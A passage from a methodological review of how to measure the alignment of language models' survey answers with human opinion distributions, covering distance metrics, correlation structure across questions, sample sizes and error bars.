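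*Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) subtracts the entropy of people's answers from the model's. A negative result means the model's answers are more concentrated than people's.

The two measures of diversity can also contradict each other. Model B's answers have more than three times the variance of people's answers, but their entropy is only 1.00, compared with 1.72 for people, because the model gives just two different answers, which are as far apart as possible. Model C has the same entropy as people because it uses the same four percentages, though for different options. So neither measure can replace a distance, because both measure how varied the answers are, whatever those answers are.

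### How often MSD and KLD disagree in practice

Libovický's results contain cases of this conflict. For English prompts and sampled replies, EuroLLM with direct prompts and Llama 3 with chain-of-thought prompts were equally close to American respondents by MSD (0.059 for both), but EuroLLM was about twice as close by KLD (0.72 versus 1.47).

Libovický also calculated how strongly the two metrics correlate across languages, countries and set-ups. The Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line describes the relationship, was 0.465. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the results, was 0.717. He calls the relationship weak in his abstract and moderate in his results. "Moderate" seems fairer, at least for the ranking, because the two metrics often put results in a similar order. However, the size of a difference on one metric is a poor predictor of its size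 on the other.

The correlation varies greatly between models:

| Model | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.276 | 0.389 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.617 | 0.656 |
| EuroLLM | 0.691 | 0.724 |
| Mistral | 0.832 | 0.925 |

Much of Llama 3's low correlation probably comes from one set-up, in which Libovický sampled the model's replies to direct prompts. Its KLD there ranged from 2.46 to 4.14, depending on the language and country, but never exceeded 2.01 in the model's other set-ups. MSD showed no such jump. Without knowing the direction of KLD and how zeros were treated, it is hard to say why KLD rose so much.

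The results behind these correlations are also related, because Libovický compared the same model answers with six countries, some of which have very similar populations. The correlations therefore rest on less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated results would provide. They support reporting more than one metric, but another group of models could easily produce different values.

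### When is a distance small?

An MSD of 0.059 is hard to interpret on its own. Hong and colleagues note that very high or low values are easy to interpret, but those in between need a baseline. Libovický uses the differences between countries as a baseline. These range in MSD from 0.009 between the United States and the United Kingdom to 0.069 between Germany and Iran, and in KLD from 0.07 to 0.44.

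These baselines make the contradiction between the metrics clearer. Of the eight set-ups with English prompts and sampled replies, five had an MSD from American respondents of no more than 0.069, which is within the range of differences between countries. Only one of the eight, Mistral with chain-of-thought prompts, had a KLD below 0.44. Libovický writes that Llama 3 with chain-of-thought prompts falls between Western and cross-cultural differences. This is true of its MSD, but its KLD of 1.47 is more than three times the largest KLD between any two of the countries.

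A stricter baseline compares people with others from the same population. The researcher splits the survey respondents randomly into two halves and measures the distance between them, which shows how much difference chance alone produces. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) did this for two psychological questionnaires and compared the results with those of many model configurations. For a questionnaire on whether people believe the world is just, the Wasserstein distance between the human halves was 0.05, with a 95% range of 0.02 to 0.09. The configurations' distance from the human answers averaged 0.19, with a range of 0.04 to 0.36. Some configurations were therefore as close to people as people were to each other, while others were far away. The baseline also depends on how many people answered. As *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*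 points out, 15 respondents give a less stable distribution than 350.

Hong and colleagues use a permutation test to avoid choosing a cut-off for the distance. They pool the human and model answers, randomly reassign them to two groups of the original sizes, and recalculate the difference many times. If the real difference is larger than almost all the random ones, they conclude that the distributions differ. They asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer 498 contentious questions as a member of various American demographic groups. For every group, the test found a difference on at least 75% of the questions. This is strong evidence that the model didn't reproduce the groups' answers, but the test doesn't measure how large the errors were, and with enough replies it will detect even a trivial difference.

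The baseline can also change which population a model seems to match best. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had ten models answer a 24-question values survey as an average person from each of 20 countries. The models matched India best, measured by raw distance from the country's real scores on six cultural dimensions. But they gave similar, middling answers for every country, and India is close to the global average.

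Sukiennik and colleagues therefore divided each country's distance from the global average by the models' distance from that country. A higher ratio is better. The United States came first with 1.99, while India scored 1.02. The models in fourth to ninth place also changed order. The ratio measures whether a model adapts to unusual countries, not how accurate it is. An error of 15 points for a country 30 points from the average gives a ratio of 2, while an error of 10 points for a country 10 points from the average gives a ratio of only 1, even though the error is smaller.

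The ratio also lets us compare the models with one that gives the global average for every country, which Sukiennik and colleagues don't do. Such a model would score 1, as long as both distances are averages over the six dimensions. Fifteen of the 20 countries scored below 1, so for those countries the models did worse on average than if they had given the global average.

### Choosing a metric

For ordered scales, normalized Wasserstein distance is the best main metric because it uses the whole distribution and counts a nearby answer as a smaller error than a distant one. MSD between averages can help show whether the model leans the same way as a population, but it should never be the only metric. The signed difference between the averages is often more informative because it also shows the direction of the lean.

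For unordered options, total variation is the easiest to interpret, and Jensen–Shannon divergence is a good alternative. A survey with both ordered and unordered questions needs two metrics. Williams and colleagues used Wasserstein distance for the ordered questions and total variation for the 18 unordered ones. Both metrics run from 0 to 1, so they could average the results. Leaving out the unordered questions changed the scores by only about 0.01.

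Researchers studying diversity of opinion should report variance for ordered scales or entropy for unordered options, for both the model and people. They also need to measure the distance between the two distributions of answers to show whether the model's varied answers are the ones people give.

KLD is mainly useful for comparison with earlier studies. Anyone who reports it should state the direction, the base of the logarithm and the treatment of zeros, since changing any of these can alter the result even when the answers stay the same.

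## Do a model's answers fit together as people's do?

All the metrics so far compare answers one question at a time. But people's opinions on different questions are correlated, and a model can match people's answers to each question while combining them in ways that people don't.

Suppose a survey asks 100 people whether religion should play a larger role in society and whether mothers of young children should stay at home. Half say yes to each question, and they are mostly the same people. Two models then each answer both questions 100 times.

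| | Yes to both | Yes on religion only | Yes on mothers only | No to both | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.6 |
| Model D | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Model E | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1 |

Both models answer yes to each question half the time, as people do, so their MSD, KLD and Wasserstein distance from people are all zero. But Model E's answer about religion determines its answer about mothers, while Model D's two answers are unrelated.

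Wu and Xiao give a real example from a 2019 Pew survey. Given the share of Americans with credit-card debt and the share with a car loan, anywhere from 0% to 40.6% could have had both. The true figure was 28.0%, but when Wu and Xiao used Jev's probabilities to fill in one answer after another, only 16.1% of the simulated population had both. Anyone using that population to study financial vulnerability would miss more than two-fifths of the people with both debts.

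### From correlations to one distance

Libovický's self-correlation distance condenses these links into one number. It starts with the human answers. For each pair of questions *i* and *j*, the researcher calculates the Pearson correlation across respondents:

*r*(*i*, *j*) = cov(*i*, *j*) / (*s*(*i*) × *s*(*j*))

The covariance, cov(*i*, *j*), is positive if people who score above average on one question tend to do so on the other. Dividing it by both standard deviations, *s*(*i*) and *s*(*j*), gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. The 143 questions form 10,153 pairs, and their correlations fill a table with one row and one column per question.

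The researcher then builds the same table for the model, with runs in place of respondents, and takes the Frobenius norm of the difference between the two tables. This means subtracting one table from the other cell by cell, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root:

distance = √( Σ (*r*ₘ(*i*, *j*) − *r*ₚ(*i*, *j*))² )

Here *r*ₘ is the model's correlation and *r*ₚ is people's. Each pair appears twice in the table, so Model D's distance from people is √(0.6² + 0.6²), or 0.85, and Model E's is √(0.4² + 0.4²), or 0.57.

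Libovický also reports the norm of each table on its own, which is high when answers are strongly linked. This is useful because the distance alone doesn't show whether a model's answers are linked too weakly or too strongly. If the correlation between two of people's answers is 0.3, models with correlations of 0 and 0.6 are equally far from it.

In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) studied how the values in models' text correlate. But Libovický later wrote that, as far as he knew, all earlier work treated survey answers as independent.

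### The best averages, but not the best structure

Libovický's results for English prompts and sampled replies are below. The norm for American respondents is 1.66.

| Model | Prompt | MSD from Americans | Norm | Distance from Americans | Distance from Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Direct | 0.073 | 0.90 | 1.26 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 | Chain-of-thought | 0.059 | 1.70 | 1.29 | 1.03 |
| Mistral | Direct | 0.041 | 1.77 | 1.17 | 0.95 |
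| Mistral | Chain-of-thought | 0.022 | 2.80 | 1.62 | 1.58 |
| EuroLLM | Direct | 0.059 | 2.55 | 1.56 | 1.44 |
| EuroLLM | Chain-of-thought | 0.125 | 2.97 | 1.74 | 1.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Direct | 0.074 | 3.33 | 2.13 | 2.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Chain-of-thought | 0.062 | 1.52 | 1.25 | 0.94 |

Mistral with chain-of-thought prompts has the lowest MSD, but its self-correlation distance of 1.62 is the sixth best of the eight. The distances between human populations are smaller, from 0.64 (Germany and China) to 0.95 (the United States and Iran). Mistral's norm is also far above the American one, which suggests that its answers are too strongly correlated with each other. Libovický found especially strong correlations among its answers about social and political attitudes.

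He calls it a paradox that the set-ups with the best averages often have the worst structure. Self-correlation distance and MSD are negatively correlated across all his results (−0.389), but for only two of the four models individually: the correlation is −0.657 for Mistral and −0.368 for Llama 3, but 0.279 for EuroLLM and 0.120 for Qwen. A set-up with good averages can therefore have poor structure, though the two don't generally go together.

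Libovický also writes that the distances between models and people consistently exceed those between human populations, and puts the former at 1.1 to 2.1. This is true of the comparison with Americans, but three of the eight set-ups have a distance of 0.95 or less from Chinese respondents.

All eight set-ups are closer to Chinese respondents than to Americans. The new metric therefore fails Libovický's check, since he expected the models to be closer to Western countries. The most likely reason is that Chinese answers are less strongly correlated (their norm is 1.13), so a model that misses the correlations is off by less.

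### An unexplained scale

The reported norms can't be plain Frobenius norms. Every question correlates perfectly with itself, so a correlation table for 143 questions has 143 ones on its diagonal, and its norm must be at least √143, or about 12. Even without the diagonal, a norm of 1.66 would mean a typical correlation of about 0.01 between Americans' answers to different questions, which is less than chance alone would produce among 2,596 respondents.

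Libovický must therefore have rescaled the numbers, but he doesn't explain how. He also seems to have treated the norms and the distances differently. The distance between two tables can never be smaller than the difference between their norms. For Qwen with direct prompts and Chinese respondents, that difference is 3.33 − 1.13 = 2.20, yet the reported distance is 2.09. Perhaps some questions were left out of only one of the calculations.

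His comparisons between models are probably still valid, as long as they concern the same country. But a new model's distance can be compared with his figures only if it is calculated exactly as in his published code. An average over the pairs of questions would be easier to interpret, because it wouldn't grow with the number of questions.

### Correlations between groups

Williams and colleagues measured structure differently in their comparison of persona prompts with OpinionGPT, the fine-tuned versions of Phi-3. They asked each question separately, so no run covered the whole questionnaire, and they correlated the ten groups' average answers instead. If the groups that value family most also respect authority most, the two questions correlate positively. Williams and colleagues left out the 18 unordered questions, which have no meaningful average.

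They then compared the model's table with the human one in two ways. The Pearson correlation between the tables' cells shows whether the same pairs of questions are linked in both tables, regardless of how strong the links are. The root mean square error (RMSE) measures how far the model's correlations typically are from the human ones.

They also worked out what very bad and very good scores would look like. For the bad score, they shuffled the human averages among the ten groups, separately for each question. This keeps the averages but destroys the links between questions. For the good score, they randomly split the human respondents in each group into two halves and compared the halves.

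| | Correlation with human table | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled human averages | −0.004 | 0.849 |
| OpinionGPT (fine-tuning) | 0.090 | 0.638 |
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.679 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.999 | 0.006 |

Fine-tuning did better on single questions for most groups, but persona prompts did better at reproducing the pattern of links between answers when measured by correlation. Fine-tuning still had the lower RMSE on that pattern. The advantage in correlation is small compared with the remaining gap to the ceiling, and a correlation of 0.158 accounts for only about 2.5% of the variation in the human table.

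When Williams and colleagues combined the questions into 12 topics, such as religious values and trust, the correlation for persona prompts rose to 0.240, while OpinionGPT's fell to −0.018. OpinionGPT now had the higher RMSE too. They suggest that this is because OpinionGPT uses a separately trained add-on for each group, which can diverge, whereas persona prompts use the same model for all ten groups.

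The floor and the ceiling make these results much easier to interpret than Libovický's, but ten groups are very few. Across ten groups, two unrelated questions would typically have a correlation of about 0.33, positive or negative, by chance. The groups also overlap, since a German woman counts both as a German and as a woman. The narrow error margins that Williams and colleagues report cover only the randomness of the replies, not how much the result depends on the choice of groups or on Phi-3, a small model.

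Correlations between groups also differ from correlations between people. Averaging removes the disagreements within each group, so the remaining correlations tend to be much stronger. The RMSE of the shuffled averages implies that the typical human correlation in this table has a magnitude of about 0.78, which would be extremely high for two survey answers from individuals. A correlation between groups can even have the opposite sign from the correlation within them. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their method loses information and propose generating whole questionnaires, one answer after another, as an alternative.

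### Is a run comparable to a respondent?

Libovický essentially used that alternative. His method treats each conversation as a respondent, but the correlations between answers come from a different source in conversations than in people.

A respondent's religion, upbringing and interests shape many answers at once. Runs of a model with the same prompt differ only in their random draws. If the researcher asked each question in a fresh conversation, these draws would be independent, and every correlation would be zero apart from chance. The correlations in Libovický's tables must therefore come from the conversation itself. When an early answer happens to rate religion as very important, it stays in the context and makes some later answers more likely.

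So without the earlier answers, there would be no correlations to measure. This isn't necessarily a flaw. If the early replies lead the model to continue as a certain kind of person would, the correlations show which opinions it treats as belonging together. But they could also come from simple repetition. With direct prompts, the conversation becomes a long list of digits, and a model that has just written several 2s may write another regardless of the question. Neighboring survey questions also tend to share a topic and a scale, so repetition could produce the same blocks of strong correlations as real opinions.

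A researcher can test for this by changing the order of the questions from run to run and reversing some of the scales. Links that depend on the content of the questions should remain. Libovický did not vary the order and notes that another order might give somewhat different results.

Wu and Xiao varied the order in which Jev filled in answers one after another. If the model's predictions all described a single population, the order wouldn't matter. Yet reversing the order of two answers changed 11.9% of the simulated population for a set of questions about race, and 8.8% for the questions about debt. On race, the error was 30.7% in one order and 24.2% in the other. Ignoring the link between those two answers gave an error of 23.1%, so letting the model build on its own earlier answer increased the error in both orders.

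Wu and Xiao also point out a difficulty with the human data. If 60% of people say yes, it may be that 60% firmly hold that view, or that everyone has a 60% chance of saying yes on a given day. We can't tell which from a survey that asks each person once. With a model, we know that differences between runs are due to chance.

### Personas as respondents

Researchers can describe a different person in each prompt, which gives the model a reason to answer differently between runs. Correlations between the answers then have a cause that precedes them, as they do in people. However, the model may follow the description too closely. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) argues that models given a persona match the answers expected from its profile much more closely than real people with that profile do.

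This would inflate the correlations. If two answers depend equally on a person's profile and otherwise vary independently, their correlation equals the share of the variation that the profile explains. If that share is 20% for people and 80% for the model, the correlation is 0.2 for people and 0.8 for the model.

Jev made an error of this kind. Among American men who said that "traditional" described them well, 56.3% thought men and women were similar in their abilities at work, compared with 78.0% of other men. Jev predicted 16.0% and 80.7%, a difference in the right direction but about three times as large.

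*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reviews several studies with similar results, including one in which simulated philosophers' answers were too strongly correlated. It connects the problem to the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 argument that most people's political beliefs are only loosely connected, and that more closely connected beliefs are found mainly among the politically engaged. If so, a model that gives every persona a consistent ideology would be simulating politically engaged people rather than the general public.

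Still, models don't always exaggerate the links between answers. Wu and Xiao measured these links by the odds ratio, which is 1 when two answers are unrelated. Americans' expectations for race relations and for public education in 2050 had an odds ratio of 7.50, but in Jev's predictions it was only 2.58. On another pair of questions, about the economic system and labor unions, Jev was almost exactly right (2.70 against 2.78).

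### Constant answers and chance correlations

Self-correlation distance also has a problem when a model always gives the same answer to a question. The correlation is then undefined, because its formula divides by the standard deviation, which is zero. This is common. Even at a temperature of 0.9, Phi-3 without a persona gave only one answer to 10 of the 193 questions that Williams and colleagues asked.

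The researcher can drop these questions or enter a zero for each missing correlation. Dropping them scores each model on a different set of questions, usually those where it is least certain. Entering zeros treats a model with a firm opinion as if its answers were unrelated. Libovický doesn't say what he did. Researchers who report the metric should state which rule they used and how many questions it affected.

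Too few runs cause the opposite problem by creating false correlations. With *N* runs, two unrelated questions typically show a correlation of about 1/√*N*, positive or negative. That is 0.2 with 25 runs and 0.1 with 100, but only 0.02 with the 2,596 Americans in the survey. Since the distance squares every difference, these errors add up over the 10,153 pairs of questions instead of canceling out. A model measured with few runs will therefore look more rigid, and farther from people, than it is.

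This noise also affects the comparison with the human baseline. Libovický's distances between countries come from samples of 1,200 to 3,036 people and contain little of it, so a model with a hundred runs would start at a disadvantage. He tested how many runs MSD and KLD need to stabilize, but not how many self-correlation distance needs.

The methods of Williams and colleagues can address this problem. A researcher with 100 runs can shuffle the model's answers to each question among the runs and recalculate the norm. Shuffling removes the real links between answers but keeps the distribution of answers to each question. If the original norm is no higher than the shuffled ones, the runs provide no evidence of structure. To set a fair ceiling, the researcher can draw 100 survey respondents at random from one country and measure their distance from that country's other respondents.

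### Should one assistant have a population's structure?

In a simulated survey, a model's answers clearly do fit together as people's do, at least for the questions the user wants to combine. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) proposes achieving this by training one model on the distribution of answers to each question and another on how the same respondent's answers depend on each other, then adjusting the combined result to match the single-question distributions. On two real surveys, this method reproduced patterns across questions more accurately than simulating each question separately, and its accuracy on single questions was competitive.

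Correlations describe how the members of a population differ. An assistant that expresses its own values and gives the same considered answer in every conversation has no such differences. Its self-correlation distance would therefore be poor or undefined, but that would hardly be a defect. The human correlations are also not an ideal that an assistant should match. Religious belief is correlated with views on working mothers in certain societies, but an assistant that respects religion need not think that mothers should stay at home.

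Human value categories may not suit models well. In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined 33 models with 21 prompts that steer a model toward particular values, and treated the 693 combinations as subjects. They looked for values that rose and fell together in the subjects' free-form text and found five groups, including social responsibility, risk-taking and rule-following. This structure scored 0.68 on a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's system of human values scored 0.56 with its four broad categories and 0.23 with its ten narrower ones. But Schwartz's system did slightly better on another index, and 0.68 is well below the 0.9 or so that psychologists usually want. The steering prompts may also have created some of the links between values.

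A model's correlations can be worth examining even without human data for comparison. Model E, from this section's example, answers yes to both questions in half its conversations and no to both in the other half. Each user therefore gets either consistently traditionalist or consistently progressive answers, at random. The averages suggest that the model has no firm view on religion or motherhood, and only the correlation between its answers to the two questions reveals the pattern.

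## How many times should each question be asked?

Averages, answer distributions and correlations become more precise with more runs. Libovický recommends anywhere from "dozens" of samples to at least 100, but in his results MSD needs about 100 and KLD needs several hundred.

The figures for the two metrics come from a single plot of Llama 3's distance from American respondents. Libovický didn't plot the other three models, the other five countries or self-correlation distance, and MSD and KLD agreed least for Llama 3. With about 100 samples, MSD stayed within 0.005 of its final value, but that tolerance is fairly loose, since the MSD between Americans and Britons is only 0.009.

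Researchers can calculate a suitable number for their own study, but it depends on the metric and on the conclusion they want to draw.

### Rare answers

Suppose a model answers a question with two options and has a 10% chance of choosing the rarer one. If the question is asked five times, the chance that all five replies choose the more common option is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the model would then appear to always give the same answer.

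A lower temperature makes the rarer option easier to miss. At *T* = 0.7, probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 become 0.037 and 0.860, which rescale to 4.2% and 95.8%. The chance that five replies all miss the rarer option is then 0.958⁵, or 81%. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a researcher needs 29 replies at a temperature of 1 and 71 at 0.7.

Libovický's nucleus sampling draws only from the most likely options that together reach 90% probability. With a direct prompt, the common option has a 96% probability on its own, so even a million replies would all be the same.

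Estimating how often a model chooses an option requires asking the question repeatedly. If the model chooses the option with probability *p*, the 95% margin of error after *N* replies is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). The margin is widest at *p* = 0.5, so keeping it to at most *w* for any *p* requires about 0.96/*w*² replies, or 96 for a margin of 10 percentage points and 384 for 5 points.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) uses the same calculation to set the number of questions. Each question offers four of ten values, so each value appears in 40% of the questions. A margin of error of 15 points requires 43 appearances per value and therefore 107 questions. With that margin, a value that a model chooses half the time could easily score from 35% to 65%.

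### Why small samples exaggerate distance

With most distance metrics, part of the random error in individual shares doesn't cancel out over a long questionnaire. If a model's answer distribution matches people's exactly, its true KLD is zero on every question. But ten replies will rarely split in exactly the right proportions, and any deviation pushes the estimate above zero. Because these errors are all positive, averaging over 143 questions doesn't cancel them.

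Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, derive the approximate size of this effect. Small samples look more concentrated than the distribution they come from, so their entropy is too low by about (*K* − 1)/(2*N*) on average, where *K* is the number of options. The same error carries over to KLD from model to people, which one can write as:

KLD = −*H*(*m*) − Σ *m*(*k*) × ln *p*(*k*)

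Here *H*(*m*) is the entropy of the model's answers, calculated with natural logarithms. The sum is correct on average, because errors in the model's shares *m*(*k*) are as likely to raise it as to lower it. The entropy estimate is too low by (*K* − 1)/(2*N*), so KLD is too high by the same amount.

For a question with ten options, the excess is about 0.45 with 10 replies and 0.045 with 100. KLD between the countries in Libovický's study ranges from 0.07 to 0.44. With 10 replies, a model that perfectly reproduced the German population's answers could therefore seem as far from Germans as Iranians are. With 100 replies, the excess is still almost two-thirds of the distance between Americans and Britons. Reducing the excess to 0.01 takes 450 replies, which fits his estimate of several hundred.

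The formula is a rough guide when *N* is not much larger than *K*. It also counts only options the model has some chance of choosing, so the excess is much smaller for a model that uses just two points of a ten-point scale.

*Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) shows that the estimated KLD from people to model exceeds the true value by an infinite amount on average when the researcher samples both distributions and puts the observed shares straight into the formula.

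MSD between averages needs fewer replies than total variation distance. Its excess on each question is the variance of the model's replies divided by the number of replies, *N*. For a variance of 0.07, like that of the human answers in the earlier four-point example, the excess is 0.007 with 10 replies and 0.0007 with 100. When the model's answers are close to people's, the excess in total variation distance shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√*N*.

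| Replies (*N*) | Margin for a 50% share | KLD excess, 4 options | KLD excess, 10 options | MSD excess, variance 0.07 | Total variation of a perfect model, 10 equally common options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 points | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.007 | 0.35 |
| 30 | ±18 points | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.002 | 0.21 |
| 100 | ±10 points | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.0007 | 0.12 |
| 500 | ±4 points | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |

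Self-correlation distance may need the most runs, because with *N* runs, chance correlations add roughly 1/*N* to each pair's squared difference. If a model's true correlations differ from people's by 0.1 on average, the squared difference is 0.01, and with 100 runs, chance adds another 0.01. The measured distance is then about 41% too high. With 500 runs, it is still about 10% too high.

Researchers can subtract the expected excess instead of collecting more replies. The simplest correction, Miller–Madow, adds (*K* − 1)/(2*N*) to the entropy, which lowers KLD by the same amount. For MSD, they subtract the observed variance of the replies divided by *N*. Arora and colleagues tested six entropy estimators on word frequencies, and all but one beat the uncorrected calculation at every sample size. They also reanalyzed a study of the association between Italian nouns' grammatical gender and the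 adjectives used for them. A better estimator reduced the estimated association from 20.0% to 11.4%.

Survey questions have far fewer options than the thousands involved in word frequencies, so survey researchers should expect smaller gains from a correction. A correction also doesn't remove random error or restore an answer that the sampling settings exclude.

### More replies or more questions

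Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, divides the uncertainty of an average score into two parts. For *Q* questions with *N* replies each:

variance of the average = (Var(*x*) + E[σ²]/*N*) / *Q*

Here *x* is a question's expected score, which is the average that endless repetition would produce. Var(*x*) measures how much the expected scores differ between questions, and E[σ²] is the average variance of the replies to a single question. (Miller writes *K* for the number of replies and *n* for the number of questions.)

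In his example, each reply scores 0 or 1 and the questions' expected scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Var(*x*) is then 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6, so with one reply per question the term in brackets is 1/4. Two replies per question reduce it by one-third, to 1/6. Four reduce it by half, and six by five-ninths. No number of replies can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because extra replies don't reduce Var(*x*).

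Doubling the number of questions, by contrast, always halves the variance. So if a researcher has a fixed number of calls and only needs the average score, asking as many questions as possible, once each, gives the lowest variance under the formula.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared two plans on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. One plan asked each question three times. The other, based on a small pilot, used the calls on new questions first and on reworded prompts once the questions ran out. With the same number of calls, asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as the pilot-based plan.

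This is consistent with Libovický's advice, because he needs to know how a model's answers to each question are distributed, not just the average score. One reply per question can't show that, however many questions he asks. He also can't add questions freely, because the World Values Survey has human answers only to its own questions. But taking 100 samples doesn't make his 143 questions more representative of human values in general.

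For the same reason, a researcher can't treat 100 replies to each of 143 questions as 14,300 independent answers. In Miller's example, doing so gives a standard error of 0.004. The formula gives 0.024, almost six times as much.

Lowering the temperature doesn't replace collecting more replies either. Miller advises against it unless the researcher wants to study the model at the lower temperature. In his example, a temperature of zero removes the variation between replies but rounds every question's score to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. It can also shift the average, which rises from 0.67 to 0.75 if the expected scores are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1.

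### These questions, or all questions like them

Miller's formula treats the questions as a random sample from a larger set. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on all similar questions. Evaluators often confuse the two.

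The standard error depends on whether the conclusion concerns only the 143 questions or all similar questions. If it concerns only the 143, Var(*x*) drops out of the formula. With 100 independent replies per question, the standard error in Miller's example is then 0.003, compared with 0.024 for all similar questions. A researcher can use the smaller figure to say that a model's answers *to this questionnaire* are closer to American than to Iranian answers, but needs the larger one to say that its *values* are closer. Even the larger figure may be too small, because social scientists chose the survey questions deliberately rather than at random, and Libovický then removed the personal ones.

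Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the differences between questions and the differences between replies at the same time. They tried the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks. It gave narrower error bars for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but it required more assumptions about the data.

The method can show whether a researcher should collect more replies to each question or add more questions. NIST's *New Report*, an online summary of the study, describes two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged about 83%. When asked the same question repeatedly, the models answered more consistently if it was about simple tables than if it was about logical fallacies. But their scores varied more across the table questions than across the fallacy questions. Extra replies would therefore help more with the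 fallacy set, while extra questions would help more with the table set.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian version of this approach, developed at the UK AI Security Institute for evaluations that may have fewer than 20 data points. It uses partial pooling, which moves the estimate for one group of questions towards the estimates for related groups. The less data a group has, the further its estimate moves.

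HiBayES also prevents the largest group of questions from dominating the overall score. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Averaging all the answers gives about 78%, whereas HiBayES puts overall performance roughly midway between the two groups. A values survey with forty questions about religion and five about trust would have a similar imbalance.

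A drawback of partial pooling in value research is that it also pulls truly unusual answers toward the average. If a model rejects one kind of authority but respects all the others, a few replies may not be enough to reveal that exception. Luettgau and colleagues also count two models as equivalent when one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. With little data, an interval can be wide enough to contain almost any other, so this rule can count models as equivalent without good evidence that they are.

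### Questions that belong together

Related questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlated scores within a group of related questions. The clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, and almost twice the ordinary one on MGSM, which repeats the same math problems in several languages. Libovický's prompts also repeat the same questions in English, German and Czech, so together they provide less information than 429 unrelated questions would.

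Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested in November 2026 whether researchers can predict this loss of precision before an evaluation. The standard formula from survey sampling multiplies the variance by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of questions per group, and ρ is the correlation between the scores of questions in the same group. Qiu drew sets of 100 math problems from a benchmark that creates variants of each problem from a template. Scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

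Answers to value questions on one topic are likely to be less alike than answers to variants of one math problem, but the effect of grouping questions by topic can still be large. If a survey has 12 questions per topic and the correlation between answers within a topic (ρ) is 0.2, the design effect is 3.2, and 143 questions provide about as much information as 45 independent ones.

Whether this penalty applies also depends on the conclusion the researcher wants to draw. Qiu grouped the problems of another math benchmark by subject and difficulty and found a large design effect when the mix of groups varied from draw to draw, but not when he kept the mix fixed. A researcher can treat the survey's topics as fixed if the goal is only to describe a model's answers on those topics, but not if it is to generalize to others.

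Replies can also form groups when a model answers the whole questionnaire in one conversation, as in Libovický's experiment. If the random errors in two answers from the same run have an average correlation of 0.1, the design effect for 143 questions is 15.2, so the average of one run is only as stable as the average of about nine independent answers. Researchers who use this design should calculate error bars from the differences between whole runs, for example by repeatedly resampling whole runs with replacement and recomputing the score.

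### Comparing two models

A comparison of two models is more precise when both answer the same questions. The researcher subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question and calculates the standard error of these differences. Questions on which both models' answers are far from people's then affect the comparison less.

If the two models' expected scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, and there is no random variation between replies, this halves the variance of the comparison. (Miller gives one-third for this example, but his own formula gives one-half.)

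*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from the model's random replies. Averaging more replies to each question reduces prediction noise. This is more useful in a paired comparison, because pairing has already removed much of the data noise.

### How much replies vary in practice

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a single reply misrepresents a model. He sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each at temperatures from 0 to 1, and had another model classify each reply as a refusal, partial help or full help. For Llama 3.1 8B, one randomly chosen reply matched the most common classification of all 20 in 92.5% of cases. Agreement rose to 95.1% with three replies and 97.8% with ten. At a fixed temperature of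 1, a single reply matched the most common classification of five replies in 90.3% of cases.

These percentages may overstate how well small samples work for a value evaluation. Larsen compared each small sample with a larger set that included the same replies, and finding the most common answer is easier than estimating how often the model gives each answer. If a model chooses an option 70% of the time, ten replies will usually identify it as the most common choice, but they could easily put its share at 50% or 90%.

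Instability also varied widely by topic. Fewer than 16 of the 20 replies agreed for 89.3% of the requests about copyrighted material and for none of the requests about self-harm. Some of the variation came from the classifier, which occasionally gave different labels to identical replies. It did so for 5.8% of the Qwen 2.5 requests whose five replies at temperature zero were all identical.

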